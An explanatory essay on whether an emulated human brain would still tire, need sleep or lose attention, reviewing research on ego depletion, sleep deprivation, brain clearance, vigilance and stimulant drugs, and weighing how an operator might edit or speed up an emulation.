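The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that self-control draws on a limited supply, and called the exhausted state "ego depletion". In the typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control while another does an easier one, and then both do the same demanding task. Many early studies found that the first group did worse on this second task. But in 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same version of the experiment with more than 2,000 participants and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2021, a project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

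These results are strong evidence against ego depletion as psychologists first described it. They are weaker evidence about fatigue over a full day's work, because the tasks lasted only minutes.

Proponents of the theory often took the limited supply to be glucose in the blood. Wiehler and colleagues point out that the brain's total energy use hardly changes with what a person is thinking about. They add that a glucose shortage should affect vision as much as self-control, but seeing does not exhaust people.

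Depletion is still a popular explanation of mental fatigue, and *A New Method for Inducing Mental Fatigue* (2025) calls it widely accepted. Part of the reason may be that "resource" is ambiguous. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (2026) notes that some researchers mean a fuel and others a limited capacity to process information. That capacity is free again as soon as the task ends, so it cannot by itself explain why someone is still tired an hour later.

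A local energy shortage is more plausible than a general one. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (Christie and Schrater, 2015) suggests that the brain protects its small reserve of glycogen, a form of glucose stored in cells called astrocytes. In their model, the brain reduces its activity before the reserve runs low and uses more of it when the reward is large. The model accounts for the effects of reward and low blood sugar on thinking, but it does not show that a day of mental work empties the reserve.

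*Neural fatigue by passive induction* (Ioannucci et al., 2023) provides some evidence that overworked cells tire locally. Repeated exposure to flickering lines was enough to cause fatigue and alter activity in the networks needed for a task, and the results point to the visual cortex. This fits poorly with any theory that confines fatigue to self-control, but the results leave open whether the cells were short of fuel or had changed in some other way.

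An emulation could run short of simulated glycogen even while its computer had plenty of electricity, but not if the model left out glycogen, or whatever the real reserve is. The operator could also refill the simulated reserve at every step with almost no extra computation. This would remove both the warning and the danger, since the brain would no longer need to save fuel. Holding a toxic by-product at its rested level would likewise remove both.

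### A signal that something else is worth more

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of mental effort tracks what a person gives up by staying on a task. Deliberate thought has a limited capacity, so someone who uses it to check invoices cannot use it to plan a holiday. If the task takes up a share f of that capacity and the best alternative is worth V per hour, the cost of continuing is roughly

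cost = f · V.

If invoices take up 80 per cent of an accountant's capacity and the best alternative use of that capacity is worth 5 units an hour, the accountant gives up 4 units an hour by doing them. If an interesting message arrives and raises the value of the best alternative to 10, the accountant gives up 8. The invoices then feel harder, even though the work and the accountant's brain chemistry are the same.

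*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) cites recent studies in which costs of this kind partly explained why fatigue and boredom rise and fall. Higher pay can also improve exhausted people's performance, which suggests that they can still do the work. *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* (Robison, 2025) reports research suggesting that challenging goals can also prevent mental fatigue.

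Brain scans are consistent with a calculation that weighs effort against reward. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* reports that people whose prefrontal cortex was more active during a task were more likely to avoid that task later. Greater prefrontal activity during a demanding task also predicted that the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, would respond less to payment for that task.

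Otto and colleagues question whether the theory can explain why harder tasks feel more effortful. People prefer an easy N-back task to a hard one, and some accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. Yet the best alternative, such as daydreaming, is worth the same whether N is 2 or 3. Proponents can reply that the harder task leaves less capacity for daydreaming, so f goes up. Otto and colleagues think this reply makes the theory too flexible, because researchers can choose whichever definition of opportunity cost fits the result.

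Wiehler and colleagues doubt that a brain with a good reason to switch tasks would need to feel tired to do so. They also point to burnout and depression, in which fatigue prevents people from enjoying the alternatives it is supposed to steer them towards. A badly calibrated fatigue signal might have this effect, but then something other than the value of the alternatives must have altered it.

The daylong experiment raises a further difficulty, because the two groups had much the same alternatives and neither was doing the letter task when they chose. Some trace of the hard work must have carried over into their choices. That trace could be a chemical change, a slow change in the strength of synapses, or a revised estimate of how unpleasant effort is.

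A mixed explanation therefore seems most likely: the brain weighs the benefits of further effort against its drawbacks, and hours of hard work increase the drawbacks. Wiehler and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and propose glutamate as the substance responsible, but the evidence for glutamate is poor.

If mental fatigue is purely a calculation of value, every faithful emulation would have it. If it also depends on brain chemistry, an emulation without that chemistry would still get bored and prefer better-paid work, but a day of hard thinking would not make it less willing to go on.

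### Fatigue at higher speeds

Running every part of an emulation faster by the same factor would not postpone fatigue in subjective time, because a by-product that causes fatigue would also build up and clear faster by that factor. At 1,000 times human speed, the six and a quarter hours of the letter experiment would take 22.5 seconds, and the emulation would be as tired at the end as the participants were.

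Speeding up the neurons but not the clearance would make the build-up worse. If the neurons ran 1,000 times as fast, the by-product would accumulate 1,000 times as fast and level off at 1,000 times the usual amount. If half of it normally cleared in two hours, the emulation would need 83 subjective days of rest to clear the same share.

A sped-up emulation judges the value of rewards faster too, but the outside world may not speed up with it. At 1,000 times human speed, a payment due in three days is more than eight subjective years away. Since people value delayed rewards less, working for that payment could feel pointless from the start. An employer could avoid this by paying the emulation in something it could use at its own speed, such as simulated leisure.

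### Editing fatigue out

Sotala argues that a mind that never got bored or tired would have a clear advantage over humans. He cites two methods suggested by the researcher Carl Shulman: replacing tired copies with a rested snapshot, or editing the brain's state to eliminate the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Edits would at least be easy to try, since an operator could readily test what happens when the neurons in some area become more or less excitable, as Nick Bostrom notes in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

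Boredom and fatigue might need separate edits. If boredom comes from a low estimate of what the task is worth, holding a by-product at its rested level would not relieve it, and a rested emulation might still want to stop.

If the operator removes boredom by editing the estimate of value, the emulation may persist at tasks that are no longer worth doing. Suppose an emulated researcher's current project yields 4·e^(−t/3) units of value per hour after t hours, because the easy progress comes first, and her best alternative yields a steady 1 unit per hour. She stops when the project's yield falls to w, the weight her brain gives to the alternative, at

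t = 3 · ln(4/w).

If her brain values the alternative correctly (w = 1), she stops after 4.2 hours. An edit that halves w keeps her at work for another 2.1 hours, in which she produces 1.5 units instead of the 2.1 she could have had elsewhere. If the edit sets w to zero, she never stops.

A smaller edit could help someone who gives up too early. If her w started at 1.5, she would stop after 2.9 hours, and lowering it to 1 would improve her results. Nobody has measured whether people usually give too much or too little weight to alternatives, and the answer probably varies by person and task. It also depends on whose values count. An employer might gain from an emulation that ignored every alternative to its job, even if the emulation had good reasons of its own to leave.

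Editing the circuits could also have mixed effects. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex before people chose whether to do a demanding memory task. According to their model of the choices, the disruption reduced the fatigue that built up with repeated effort. It also made people discount rewards more steeply for the effort involved. An operator who copied this intervention might get a worker who tired more slowly but was more reluctant to start.

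Sotala warns mainly about minds that edit their own motivation. One danger is "wireheading", in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. In his example, an emulation upset by the deaths of its friends gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. A tired emulation could do something similar by making every hour of work feel like a success. It would then lack the disappointment that prompts people to change their approach, and as Sotala points out, it might no longer want to repair the fault.

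Even without self-deception, the edited mind may become worse at pursuing its original goals. A doctor who edits herself to enjoy paperwork might neglect her patients. Sotala mentions two possible safeguards: intensive testing of edited copies and a formal proof that the change leaves the mind's goals intact. Such a proof seems infeasible for an emulation, since researchers would first have to say exactly how trillions of synapses represent a person's goals.

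Testing is more practical, but the tests should not measure endurance alone, because an edited copy might score best by having lost the ability to quit. They should include projects that become hopeless halfway through and better opportunities that appear while the copy is busy. A rested, well-informed, unedited copy could judge whether the edited one stopped at the right time. The tests would also need to last for subjective months, since a small change in what a person finds worthwhile might not show in a single day's work.

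## Sleep: whether an emulated brain would still need it

An emulated person might need sleep for either of two reasons. If the model copies the circuits that make people sleepy, the person will get sleepy every evening, whether or not sleep benefits the emulated brain. Sleep may also serve functions that an emulated brain needs. An operator could probably remove the sleepiness much more easily than replace those functions.

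### What people lose without sleep

*Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) describes a laboratory experiment, published in 2003, in which healthy young adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. The four-hour and six-hour groups had 13 people each, and the eight-hour group had eight. Every two hours while awake, participants took tests that included ten minutes of reacting to signals. The researchers counted any response of half a second or longer as a lapse.

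Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group but rose steadily in the other two, fastest in the four-hour group. After two weeks on four hours a night, participants lapsed nearly as often as 13 other people did in the daytime during 88 hours without sleep.

Participants who slept too little barely noticed how much their performance had declined. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* reports that 14 short nights raised their ratings on one sleepiness scale by about one point, while three days without sleep raised them by more than two. The six-hour and four-hour groups felt similarly sleepy, although their performance differed. An emulation's report that it felt fine would therefore be poor evidence that it could do without sleep.

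Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time participants had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours at a stretch. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours a day, which is 2.2 hours over that threshold, or about 30 excess hours over two weeks. With four hours in bed, the excess is about 58 hours. Missing one night, and so staying awake for 40 hours, produces an excess of about 24 hours. By this rule, two weeks of six-hour nights causes slightly more lapses than one night without sleep.

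On a mental arithmetic test, the eight-hour group improved steadily with practice, while the four-hour group hardly improved but did not get worse. Without the eight-hour group for comparison, short nights would have seemed harmless. Anyone testing whether an emulation can stay awake indefinitely would likewise need to compare it with a copy that slept.

### Sleep pressure and the daily clock

Van Dongen and Dinges explain sleepiness as the result of two processes. Sleep pressure builds up during waking and falls during sleep. Meanwhile a clock in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, follows a cycle of about 24 hours and promotes wakefulness, most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning. Sleepiness is roughly the difference,

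sleepiness = P − C,

where P is sleep pressure and C is the clock's push towards wakefulness. During the day P and C rise together, so people stay about equally alert. At night C falls while P is still high, and they fall asleep. This explains why the people who stayed awake for 88 hours got worse from one day to the next but always did better by day than by night.

During sleep, P falls fastest when it is highest, which ought to limit the harm from sleeping too little. Suppose, for illustration, that P rises by one unit for every hour awake and halves with every three hours of sleep. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night then wakes with a P of about 3. On four hours a night, morning P climbs for about four days and then levels off near 13, because the faster fall each night balances the extra time awake. In the experiment, however, lapses were still increasing after two weeks.

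Something slower than ordinary sleep pressure must therefore build up from week to week. Van Dongen and Dinges mention two possibilities: a running total of excess time awake, or a gradual increase in people's sensitivity to lost sleep. Neither account specifies what changes in the brain, so it is unclear how detailed a model would have to be to include that change. An emulation that performed well through three sleepless subjective days might still deteriorate over the next two weeks.

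If the model has variables for P and C, an operator could hold P at its morning level and C at its early-evening level. The emulated person would then feel alert at all hours. Whether this would be safe depends on what else sleep does.

### Clearing waste from the tissue

One popular theory is that sleep washes waste out of the brain, including beta-amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease that collects in the fluid between cells. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on mice in a 2013 paper, which Science in the Classroom reprints with annotations as *Deep clean your brain in one easy step*. They injected dye into the fluid surrounding the brain, and about 95 per cent less of it entered the cortex in awake mice than in sleeping ones. The space between cells took up 14 per cent of the tissue in awake mice and 23 per cent in sleeping ones. When they injected labelled beta-amyloid into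 the cortex, it disappeared twice as fast during sleep.

Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, came to the opposite conclusion. They point out that the amount of dye in a region depends on how fast it leaves as well as how fast it arrives, so dye could build up in a sleeping brain because less of it escapes. To separate the two, they injected a small dye deep inside mouse brains and compared how much reached the front of the cortex with how much would have arrived if none had left the brain. According to Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research, awake mice had less than a third of that amount after two to three hours, while sleeping or anaesthetised mice had about half.

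In Alzforum's report, Alan Verkman calls this result convincing. Benjamin Plog and Jonathan Kipnis raise several objections, including that the researchers injected unusually large volumes of fluid in one experiment, which could have distorted the tissue, and excluded recordings that fitted their theoretical curves poorly. Kaoru Yamada and Takeshi Iwatsubo add that the brain removes many proteins in ways a small dye cannot reveal, such as breaking them down. Jurgen Claassen, whose early work had supported the washing theory, later found no extra beta-amyloid in harbour pilots who had slept irregularly for 20 years.

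The dispute has continued. Franks and Wisden (2025), who led the 2024 work, replied to a critique entitled *A curious concept of CNS clearance*. In *Sleep reduces CSF concentrations of beta-amyloid and tau*, a randomised study of healthy adults, Lyckenvik, Olsson and colleagues (2025) report lower levels of both proteins in the fluid around the brain after sleep. This could be because sleep speeds up their removal or because the brain produces less of them while asleep. *From run-to-failure to condition-based care* describes another 2025 study, by Hauglund and colleagues, in which rhythmic changes in noradrenaline during sleep made blood vessels pulsate and pump fluid through the brain. Kipnis, Benveniste and colleagues acknowledge in *Resolving the mysteries of brain clearance and immune surveillance* that the routes the fluid takes are still debated. The 24 researchers include Maiken Nedergaard,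 who first proposed the washing theory.

An emulation accumulates no waste unless someone includes waste in the model, so it would not need sleep to remove waste, whether or not Miao and colleagues are right. But if they are right, waste removal becomes a weaker explanation of why brains sleep, and explanations that involve learning become more likely. An emulation would have more trouble doing without sleep if sleep supports learning.

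### Strain in the mitochondria

Sleep may also repair mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with usable energy. *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* (Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity in single brain cells from rested and sleep-deprived fruit flies. In a group of neurons that control sleep, nearly all the genes that became more active after sleep loss were involved in producing energy. The mitochondria in these neurons had broken into smaller pieces, and the cells were destroying more of them. The changes in shape reversed after the flies caught up on sleep.

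*Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep* (Sarnataro, 2025) explains how changes in mitochondria could make a fly sleepy. As the need for sleep grows, dopamine inhibits the sleep-control neurons, so they use less energy. Their mitochondria then split and produce reactive forms of oxygen, which can damage cells. These chemicals prepare the neurons to bring on sleep. Once dopamine stops inhibiting them, the neurons become active and use up energy, and their mitochondria join together again.

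This is good evidence about what triggers sleep in flies, but weaker evidence about what sleep is for, because sleep may do more than address its trigger. Sarnataro also reports that sleep loss disturbs mitochondria across species, particularly in brain regions that need a lot of energy. *The mitochondrial theory of sleep* goes further, arguing that mitochondria connect most of the rival theories, including those about memory, waste and energy.

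### Leaving tissue upkeep out of the model

A model of spiking neurons has no waste to clear and no mitochondria to maintain, so it needs no time for either task. Researchers could safely omit both if nothing else in the brain depended on them, but there are at least two reasons to think something might.

The space between cells affects signalling as well as cleaning. If it grows from 14 to 23 per cent of the tissue, the same amount of a substance released into it is only about 60 per cent as concentrated. Xie and colleagues expect this to affect how glutamate and other signalling chemicals spread. A model with a fixed amount of space would therefore get some of the brain's activity wrong during waking, sleep or both.

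An emulation could also lack the trigger for sleep. If human sleep-control neurons respond to their mitochondria as the flies' neurons seem to, an emulation that leaves out mitochondria might never feel sleepy. It could still need sleep to maintain its memories, and the operator would then have to schedule the sleep and start it artificially.

### Looking after what the brain has learned

Sleep researchers Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that learning strengthens synapses overall during the day and that sleep scales them back down. Stronger synapses use more energy and space, and if they kept growing, neurons would eventually respond to almost anything. Scaling leaves memories in place because it largely preserves the synapses' relative strengths. If one synapse has a strength of 12 and another 6, reducing both by a sixth gives 10 and 5, and the first is still twice as strong.

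In 2017 their laboratory reported electron-microscope measurements from mouse cortex. The area where two neurons met at a synapse was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after a period awake, although the largest synapses changed little. Other researchers have seen mice grow new synaptic contacts during sleep after learning a movement, so sleep clearly does not shrink every connection. Researchers disagree mostly about whether shrinking is its main effect.

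An emulation does not need to save space or energy at its synapses, since storing a strong synapse takes no more memory than storing a weak one. It would still have the problem of overexcitable neurons. If total synaptic strength grew by 5 per cent a day (another invented figure), it would more than quadruple in 30 days.

A second theory is that the sleeping brain replays recent experiences to store them more permanently. When a rat runs through a maze, neurons in its hippocampus, a region needed for new memories, fire in an order that follows its route. The same sequences recur while it sleeps, often many times faster. Rats learn less well when experimenters interrupt the bursts of brain activity that accompany replay. But replay also happens while rats rest awake, so it may not require sleep.

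The arithmetic results from the 2003 experiment are tentative evidence that sleep matters for learning in people too. After two nights of recovery, participants who had slept short nights still had not caught up with the eight-hour group. They may have learned less in the first place, rather than just being unable to use what they had learned while short of sleep, though two nights may also have been too little rest.

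### Simulated networks with a sleep phase

Artificial neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when they learn a new one. The two skills share connections, and training on the new skill changes those connections without preserving the old one. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) gave such networks a sleep-like phase between training sessions. During this phase, the networks received noise instead of examples, and a simple local rule strengthened connections between units that were active together. The noise reactivated old patterns of activity, and the networks recovered their ability to do tasks that they would otherwise have forgotten.

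*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, also from 2022, reports a similar result in a network closer to a brain because its neurons fire spikes. After learning one task and then another, the network scored 52 per cent on the old task, no better than chance, and 69 per cent on the new one. Mixing practice on both tasks preserved the old skill, and so did alternating training on the new task with periods of sleep, without further practice on the old one.

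Sleep can also keep a network stable. Watkins, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Using sinusoidally-modulated noise as a surrogate for slow-wave sleep*, studied a spiking network that learned to recognise features in its input. Some of its neurons began responding to pure noise as if the features were there. Noise that rose and fell in slow waves, as activity does in deep sleep, weakened these neurons' connections until they stopped responding to pure noise. Watkins and colleagues suggest that deep sleep may similarly prevent neurons in the cortex from "hallucinating". *Thalamo-cortical spiking model of incremental learning combining perception, context and NREM-sleep-mediated noise-resilience* (2020) also links a sleep phase to better resistance to noise.

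These early results come from networks far simpler than a brain. They show that a sleep-like phase can protect memories, but brains may protect theirs in other ways. Brains also lose skills much less easily. The networks could lose a skill during the next lesson, while people who go three nights without sleep become slow and inattentive but can still read. If an emulation's memories did need sleep, going without it would probably damage them gradually.

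The sleep phases also depended on noise to set off activity. An operator who had removed neural noise from an emulation to make it more accurate might have to restore some during sleep.

### Other ways to do the same work

An emulation could avoid this upkeep by not learning. The operator could prevent lasting changes to its synapses, but the person would remember almost nothing of the day afterwards. An emulation that keeps learning by the brain's own rules would need either sleep or some procedure that does the same job.

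The scaling of synapses during sleep looks fairly easy to replace. After each simulated minute, the program could multiply the strength of every synapse on a neuron by W/Σw, where W is the neuron's total synaptic strength when rested and Σw is its present total. This would restore the rested total without sleep. It would not copy sleep exactly, because the mouse measurements suggest that sleep spares the largest synapses, which may hold the most important memories.

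Replacing replay would be harder. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* describes three methods engineers use to prevent forgetting in artificial networks. They can retrain the network on the old material, have another model generate imitations of it, or freeze the synapses that matter most to the old memories. Retraining requires the original data, and although an operator could record everything an emulated person saw and heard after being switched on, there would be no recording of the 40 years before the brain was scanned. Freezing synapses would protect memories of those years, but the frozen synapses could not take part in new learning.

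Imitated experiences are more promising, because the brain itself could generate them. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, note that the standard method works well on simple problems but is hard to scale to complicated ones. Their network replays its internal patterns of activity instead of full imitations of the input. This reduced forgetting even when the network learned to sort pictures into 100 categories, a few categories at a time, without storing any of the pictures. For an emulation, such replay would be very like sleep, unless it could run in the background while the person was awake.

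### Sleeping faster

If an emulation needs sleep, it could get it in much less than eight hours of clock time. At 1,000 times human speed, eight subjective hours take 28.8 seconds. Sleep is especially easy to speed up because a sleeping brain needs very little input, so it does not have to wait for the slower outside world. An emulation could work at human speed alongside human colleagues all day and then sleep during a half-minute break.

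The simulated chemistry would have to speed up with the neurons during sleep, as it would in waking thought. Otherwise, memories would barely have begun to stabilise by the time the emulation woke.

The emulation's body clock would also run fast during sleep, so its day would last 16 hours of real time, and it would live three days for every two of its colleagues'. It would not get jet lag if the lights in its simulated room followed its body clock, but it would often feel ready for bed in the middle of the morning at the office.

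Simulating sleep faster saves time but doesn't reduce the computation required. An emulation that sleeps for eight of every 24 subjective hours uses a third of its computing on sleep, so each waking hour requires an hour and a half of simulation. Simulating only the useful parts of sleep could reduce this, but nobody yet knows which parts those are.

The operator would also need 1,000 times the usual computing power for those 28.8 seconds. Emulations could take turns on one fast machine, which could in principle put 3,000 of them through a full night's sleep every day, but moving them there would be difficult. Even a spiking model, at 8,000 terabytes, would take more than two hours to transfer each way at one terabyte a second.

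## Attention span: holding attention on a task for longer

A well-rested person who feels wide awake can still fail to keep their mind on a dull task. "Attention span" may refer to how long a person can watch for a rare signal before starting to miss it, how often their thoughts drift, or how long they stay with a demanding project. These are different abilities. For example, a novelist can work on one book for five years even though her mind wanders every few minutes. The number of things a person can attend to at once is also a separate matter.

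### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. According to the book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

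Mackworth, who published his first results in 1948, also found that the decline was easy to reverse. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Whatever wears out during a watch recovers much faster than a person does after six hours of hard mental work.

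Modern tests are shorter. In the psychomotor vigilance test, which sleep researchers use, people press a key as soon as a counter starts running. In another common test, they respond to every digit except one, such as 3, and make mistakes if they respond automatically. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ability to react quickly from the ability to decide whether a rare signal has appeared. Caffeine and exercise affect these abilities differently, so an emulation might need a separate edit for each ability.

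### Three ways to miss a signal

A watcher may miss more signals because they have become harder to tell from the background, because she has become more cautious about reporting them, or because she is not attending. Signal detection theory separates the first two. It treats the evidence at each moment as a number that varies along a bell curve, with a higher average when a signal is present. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. The watcher reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a threshold c, measured from the background average. If she is not attending for a share l of the time, then

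hits = (1 − l) · Φ(d′ − c) and false alarms = (1 − l) · Φ(−c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The table starts with d′ = 2, c = 1 and l = 0, and then changes one value at a time.

| Change during the watch | Signals reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| More caution (c rises to 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
| Poorer discrimination (d′ falls to 1.5) | 69% | 16% |
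| Lapses (l rises to 0.18) | 69% | 13% |

All three changes make the watcher miss the same number of signals, and only the false-alarm rate distinguishes them. Many vigilance tests are so easy that people make hardly any false alarms from the start. The rate can then barely fall, so growing caution looks like poorer discrimination.

Studies disagree about whether people get worse at telling targets from non-targets during a long task. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found that discrimination got worse in most of them. In 2016, however, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words, and for one group they included animals without four legs to provoke more false alarms. Comparing only the responses to targets and lures, they found that people had become more cautious but no worse at telling the two apart. Other researchers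 objected that Thomson's argument ignored much of the older literature. Later studies fitted a full curve of performance against signal strength. One found poorer discrimination, more caution and more lapses, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that subsequent ones found only the changes in caution and lapses to be reliable. I would bet that those two are the main causes of the decline in most tasks, with poorer discrimination adding to them when events come fast and each has to be compared with a remembered standard.

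Growing caution may even be sensible. People who start a watch tend to expect too many signals, and they report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this account. Editing an emulation to stay as ready to report signals as it was in the first minute would recover the missed signals, but it would also bring back the false alarms.

### Why attention slips

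According to the overload theory, constant watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. This is supported by evidence that performance often declines more when the task is harder, and that sleep loss makes the decline worse. According to the underload theory, monotony causes the decline because people get bored, begin to respond mindlessly and think about something else. This is supported by experiments in which people did worse at an undemanding monitoring task than at two tasks at once.

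Experiments on task difficulty have not settled the argument. In one, the decline began with the first signal when people watched three displays instead of one. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. One recent study found a decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load. That would reconcile the theories, but the result has not always replicated.

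Studies of mind-wandering test this more directly. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025) pooled 68 research reports in which experimenters interrupted people to ask what they were thinking about, with nearly half a million answers from more than 10,000 people. Minds wandered more as tasks went on. Medical Xpress' *Our minds drift more as tasks drag on, researchers find* (2024) adds that people were typically off-task at least half the time near the end, and that easy and difficult tasks did not differ systematically. This is some evidence against any theory in which attention drifts solely because a task is too easy or too hard.

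A third family of theories assumes that the capacity to attend stays constant but people gradually apply less of it to the task. In Brosowsky et al.'s (2020) version, motivation wanes and mind-wandering follows. Another version applies the theory that fatigue reflects the value of doing something else. These theories explain why a telephone call helps, which is hard to explain if the watcher has run out of some resource. They also fit the finding that rewards improve performance, though only briefly, and a study of people checking mammograms for cancer, a high-stakes task in which the ability to spot the signs did not decline over time.

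But people's attention often drifts without their choosing to stop. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance*, 30 people doing the psychomotor vigilance test reported unintentional mind-wandering at 42 per cent of the interruptions and intentional mind-wandering at 26 per cent. Mind-wandering rose between the first and second quarters of the test and then levelled off. The brain may weigh alternatives unconsciously, or the ability to hold a goal in mind may weaken. The "resource control" theory combines the two. In this theory, the resources stay constant and thoughts drift by default, but the control that keeps them on the task declines as people adopt less effortful strategies. The theory has some early support but has been tested little.

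The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely an artefact of making people watch for things they do not care about. It also occurs outside the laboratory, since drivers who supervise automated cars get worse at noticing critical events. Still, his argument suggests that an emulated person who finds the work absorbing may need no edit to sustain attention.

### Attention in pulses

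Attention also fluctuates over much shorter periods. In experiments on people and monkeys, the chance of detecting a faint target rises and falls roughly four to eight times a second, even at a place the subject is deliberately watching. One interpretation is that the brain alternates between sampling that place and brief periods when attention can shift elsewhere more easily. The evidence is contested because irregular fluctuations can pass some of the usual statistical tests for a rhythm.

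If the rhythm is real, attention that seems continuous is already a series of brief samples, and an operator might try to hold the emulation in the sampling phase. This could help it catch very brief signals, but it might also leave it stuck on one spot if attention moves during the other phase. It also wouldn't obviously extend how long the emulation can keep watch, since the cycle lasts a fraction of a second and the vigilance decrement develops over minutes.

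### Faster, slower or starting again

A uniform speed-up would shorten all these spans in clock time but, as with fatigue, leave them unchanged in subjective time. It would help indirectly with longer projects, because fewer outside events would give the emulation a reason to quit. At 1,000 times human speed, five subjective years of work take less than two days, and a sponsor is unlikely to lose interest, or a rival to publish first, in that time.

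Running faster would make an emulated mind much worse at watching the ordinary world, because the task would be extremely dull. Signals in the classic vigilance experiments came about 30 times an hour, or one every two minutes. At 1,000 times human speed, those signals would arrive about 33 subjective hours apart.

Slowing the watcher down looks more promising. At a tenth of human speed, a two-hour watch lasts only 12 subjective minutes. However, events would arrive ten times as often in subjective time and be visible for a tenth as long, and each of these changes makes signals harder for people to detect. The method would suit a display that changes slowly, such as a gauge in a power station, but fail on a radar screen.

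Restarting an emulation from a snapshot would return it to the beginning of its watch. An emulation restarted every five minutes would never reach the steepest losses, but it would keep forgetting how rare the signals are. If growing caution comes from learning, each restart would bring back the early false alarms. The operator could avoid these by taking the snapshot after a practice session and a short break.

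A simpler arrangement would be for two copies to take turns, with short breaks in between. Dolphins do something a little like this, since they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. That is probably why, in an experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, they kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours without stopping.

### Editing arousal and reward

To lengthen the attention span itself, an operator would probably start with noradrenaline and dopamine. The locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, releases noradrenaline across much of the brain. People do poorly on attention tasks when its activity is low, because they are drowsy or disengaged, and when it is high, because they are easily distracted. Dopamine helps determine how much effort a reward seems worth.

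Modellers often represent noradrenaline as a change in gain, which is how steeply a neuron's output responds to its input. If a neuron's output is

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−g·x)),

where x is its net input and g its gain, then inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27 when g is 1. When g is 3, they give 0.95 and 0.05. Higher gain separates strong inputs from weak ones more sharply, but if a distraction happens to be the strong input, the higher gain favours the distraction.

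The edit would depend on the emulation's level of detail. Neurotransmitter concentrations first appear at level 6, so in a simpler model the operator would have to change their effects, such as g, directly. Either way, the edit could apply to one region for ten minutes and change from moment to moment with the emulation's performance. By contrast, a pill reaches the whole brain and body and wears off over hours.

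Drug studies are still the closest we have to a test of such edits. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses in people who were not sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved sustained attention by 0.42 standard deviations, so an average person taking it would do about as well as someone at the 66th percentile without it. Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, improved overall performance across all kinds of test by 0.12 standard deviations, and d-amphetamine had no detectable effect.

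These figures are less certain than they look. Roberts and colleagues could not get the data they needed from 23 studies, and a 2010 analysis found almost the reverse in rested people, that modafinil improved attention and methylphenidate improved memory. A higher average score on a test of sustained attention also does not show that people could sustain their attention for longer. Animal experiments address the decline in attention during a task more directly. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed it in two-year-old rats, and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders.

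Part of methylphenidate's benefit may come through motivation. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* cites research in which the drug made students find monotonous work, such as mathematical exercises, more interesting. If so, an edit that copied the drug's effects would partly change what the emulation cares about, with the same risks as editing out boredom.

### More effort, worse results

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested the same three drugs on problems that need planning. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which, in each of four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they worked on eight "knapsack" problems, twice each, trying to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight solves the easy problems but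 selects the wrong items in the hard ones.

Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference to that, but they slightly lowered the value of the knapsacks people settled for. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest with the placebo. They also moved items in and out about six more times per problem, and about seven more times with d-amphetamine, but each move achieved less. The first full knapsack people tried on the drugs shared fewer items with the best one, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

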